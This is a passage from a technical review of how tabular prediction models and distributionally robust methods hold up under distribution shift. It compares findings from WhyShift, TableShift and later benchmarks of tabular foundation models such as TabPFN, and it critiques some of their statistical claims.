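The California model in WhyShift lost about ten points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, and the largest changes were among college-educated people in jobs such as management, business and education. Liu and colleagues guessed that language mattered and added each person's English proficiency from the census records, which reduced the loss to about two points. The same variable made no real difference in South Dakota, so it helped with one particular shift but did not improve the model in general.

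Adding 250 labelled people from Puerto Rico to the training data also improved accuracy, and the gain was larger when they came from the group with the largest changes than when they were a random sample. Finding this group requires some target labels first. Still, at least where outcomes are easy to observe, collecting labels this way takes less effort than searching for a better uncertainty set.

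Example-level DRO can represent changes that affect only some inputs. In WhyShift it was competitive in three of seven settings and did poorly in the others. It improved considerably when Liu and colleagues chose its hyperparameters using labelled target data. The benchmark didn't include AdvShift or label group DRO. It did include simpler methods that balance the classes by weighting or subsampling, but these had no clear advantage over the boosted trees they were built on.

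The two benchmarks also give different results on whether a model's accuracy in the training domain predicts its accuracy in the target. Gardner and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 and recommend improving training-domain accuracy. But they pool 15 tasks, and a task that is easy in one domain tends to be easy in the other, which creates a correlation even if the ranking of methods changes between domains in every task. Liu and colleagues looked at one pair of domains at a time. In the six natural shifts they plot, training-domain accuracy explained between 4% and 75% of the variation in target accuracy, and the relation was weakest for traffic accidents in California and Oregon. Comparing models within one pair of domains should be more relevant to someone choosing a model for a single deployment.

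### Robust methods in later evaluations

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; latest version August 2025), by the same team, extends WhyShift and tests 45 methods on 172 domain pairs from eight datasets. Changes in p(y|x) were again the most common, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how its settings were chosen affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius did, which is consistent with CatBoost's lead over every DRO method in TableShift.

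Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, offer a theoretical reason why robust methods can disappoint. Most theory bounds the loss in the worst case over the uncertainty set, whereas they bound the extra loss on the actual target. For Wasserstein DRO with radius r, their bound has the form

L × (distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the set) + penalty(r) + a remainder that doesn't depend on r

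Here L limits how fast the loss can change as the inputs change. If the target distribution is 0.3 away from the training distribution, raising the radius r from 0 to 0.3 reduces the first term to zero, and raising it further only increases the penalty. Without information about the shift, one can't tell which radius is best, and the paper notes that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible.

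This fits the finding that DRO improved when Liu and colleagues tuned it on target data. But the argument is about upper bounds for Wasserstein sets, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower loss. The situation can be worse for a set of label proportions, because a larger radius may bring the set no closer to the target if the real change is in p(x|y).

*TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies feature shift, in which columns available during training disappear or new ones arrive. This is a change in the columns themselves rather than in frequency, and reweighting can't prepare a model for a missing column when every training row has it.

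### Tabular foundation models

The biggest change in this field since TableShift is the arrival of tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN is the best-known family. Each is a large network pretrained on millions of tables, most of them synthetic. Given labelled rows from a new task and the rows to predict, the network predicts their labels in a single pass without changing its parameters. Methods like AdvShift can't be used in this mode because there is no training loop on the new task. One can still choose which labelled rows to supply, or correct the output probabilities afterwards.

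*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared TabPFN v2 with six other models on nine datasets from WhyShift and TableShift. Boosted trees did best under shift, with average ranks of 2.0 for CatBoost and 2.25 for XGBoost, compared with 4.25 for TabPFN v2. XGBoost's accuracy lead over TabPFN v2 was smaller under covariate shift than under concept shift.

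Without a shift, TabPFN v2 matched the other models on accuracy and ROC-AUC but did worse on balanced accuracy and F1. This suggests that it ranked the examples well but predicted the majority class too often. If so, moving the decision threshold might fix much of the problem, as with the output corrections for label shift, though Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

Newer versions still have a shift gap. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models, including TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, on HELOC, Voting and Childhood Lead. They measured ROC-AUC, which avoids the problem of constant answers. ROC-AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 under shift, most on Childhood Lead and least on Voting, where the target domain is the US South.

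HELOC's training-domain test set has about 71 positive examples and Childhood Lead's has about 43, so each ROC-AUC measured on these sets has a standard error of around 0.04. Repeating the runs with five random seeds doesn't reduce this error if the same people are in the test set each time. Even the largest loss could therefore be mostly noise. The paper states that every model got worse on every dataset, but its breakdown includes some small improvements.

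Loza and colleagues describe HELOC as a case of label shift. Its label proportions change a lot, but TableShift splits the data by estimated credit risk, which also changes the mix of applicants. Under pure label shift, the ROC-AUC should not fall. Loza and colleagues also conclude that pre-training on real tables doesn't make a model more robust, but their comparison is unreliable because the "real data" group includes TabFM, which they describe as trained on synthetic tables.

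Since developers generate most of the training tables, they can build shifts into them. *TAFFY*, by Li and colleagues, does this for half of its synthetic tasks, combining up to four related environments in each. It had the lowest average rank on 11 collections of benchmarks, but those collections test general prediction rather than robustness to shift. Each environment in its synthetic tasks also supplies both labelled rows and rows to predict, so the model learns to use mixed data rather than to predict for an environment it has no examples of. An earlier variant, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, comes closer to the latter by training on synthetic relations that change over time and predicting later periods.

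Other work tries to detect harmful shifts rather than prevent the damage. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) applies a detector to TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2 on 14 datasets, with shifts that range from catastrophic to benign. Its main measure is the share of harmful cases the detector catches at a 5% false-alarm rate. A detector that ignores benign shifts would also be useful alongside a label-shift correction, because it could warn the user when the model starts to fail for a reason that new label proportions can't explain.
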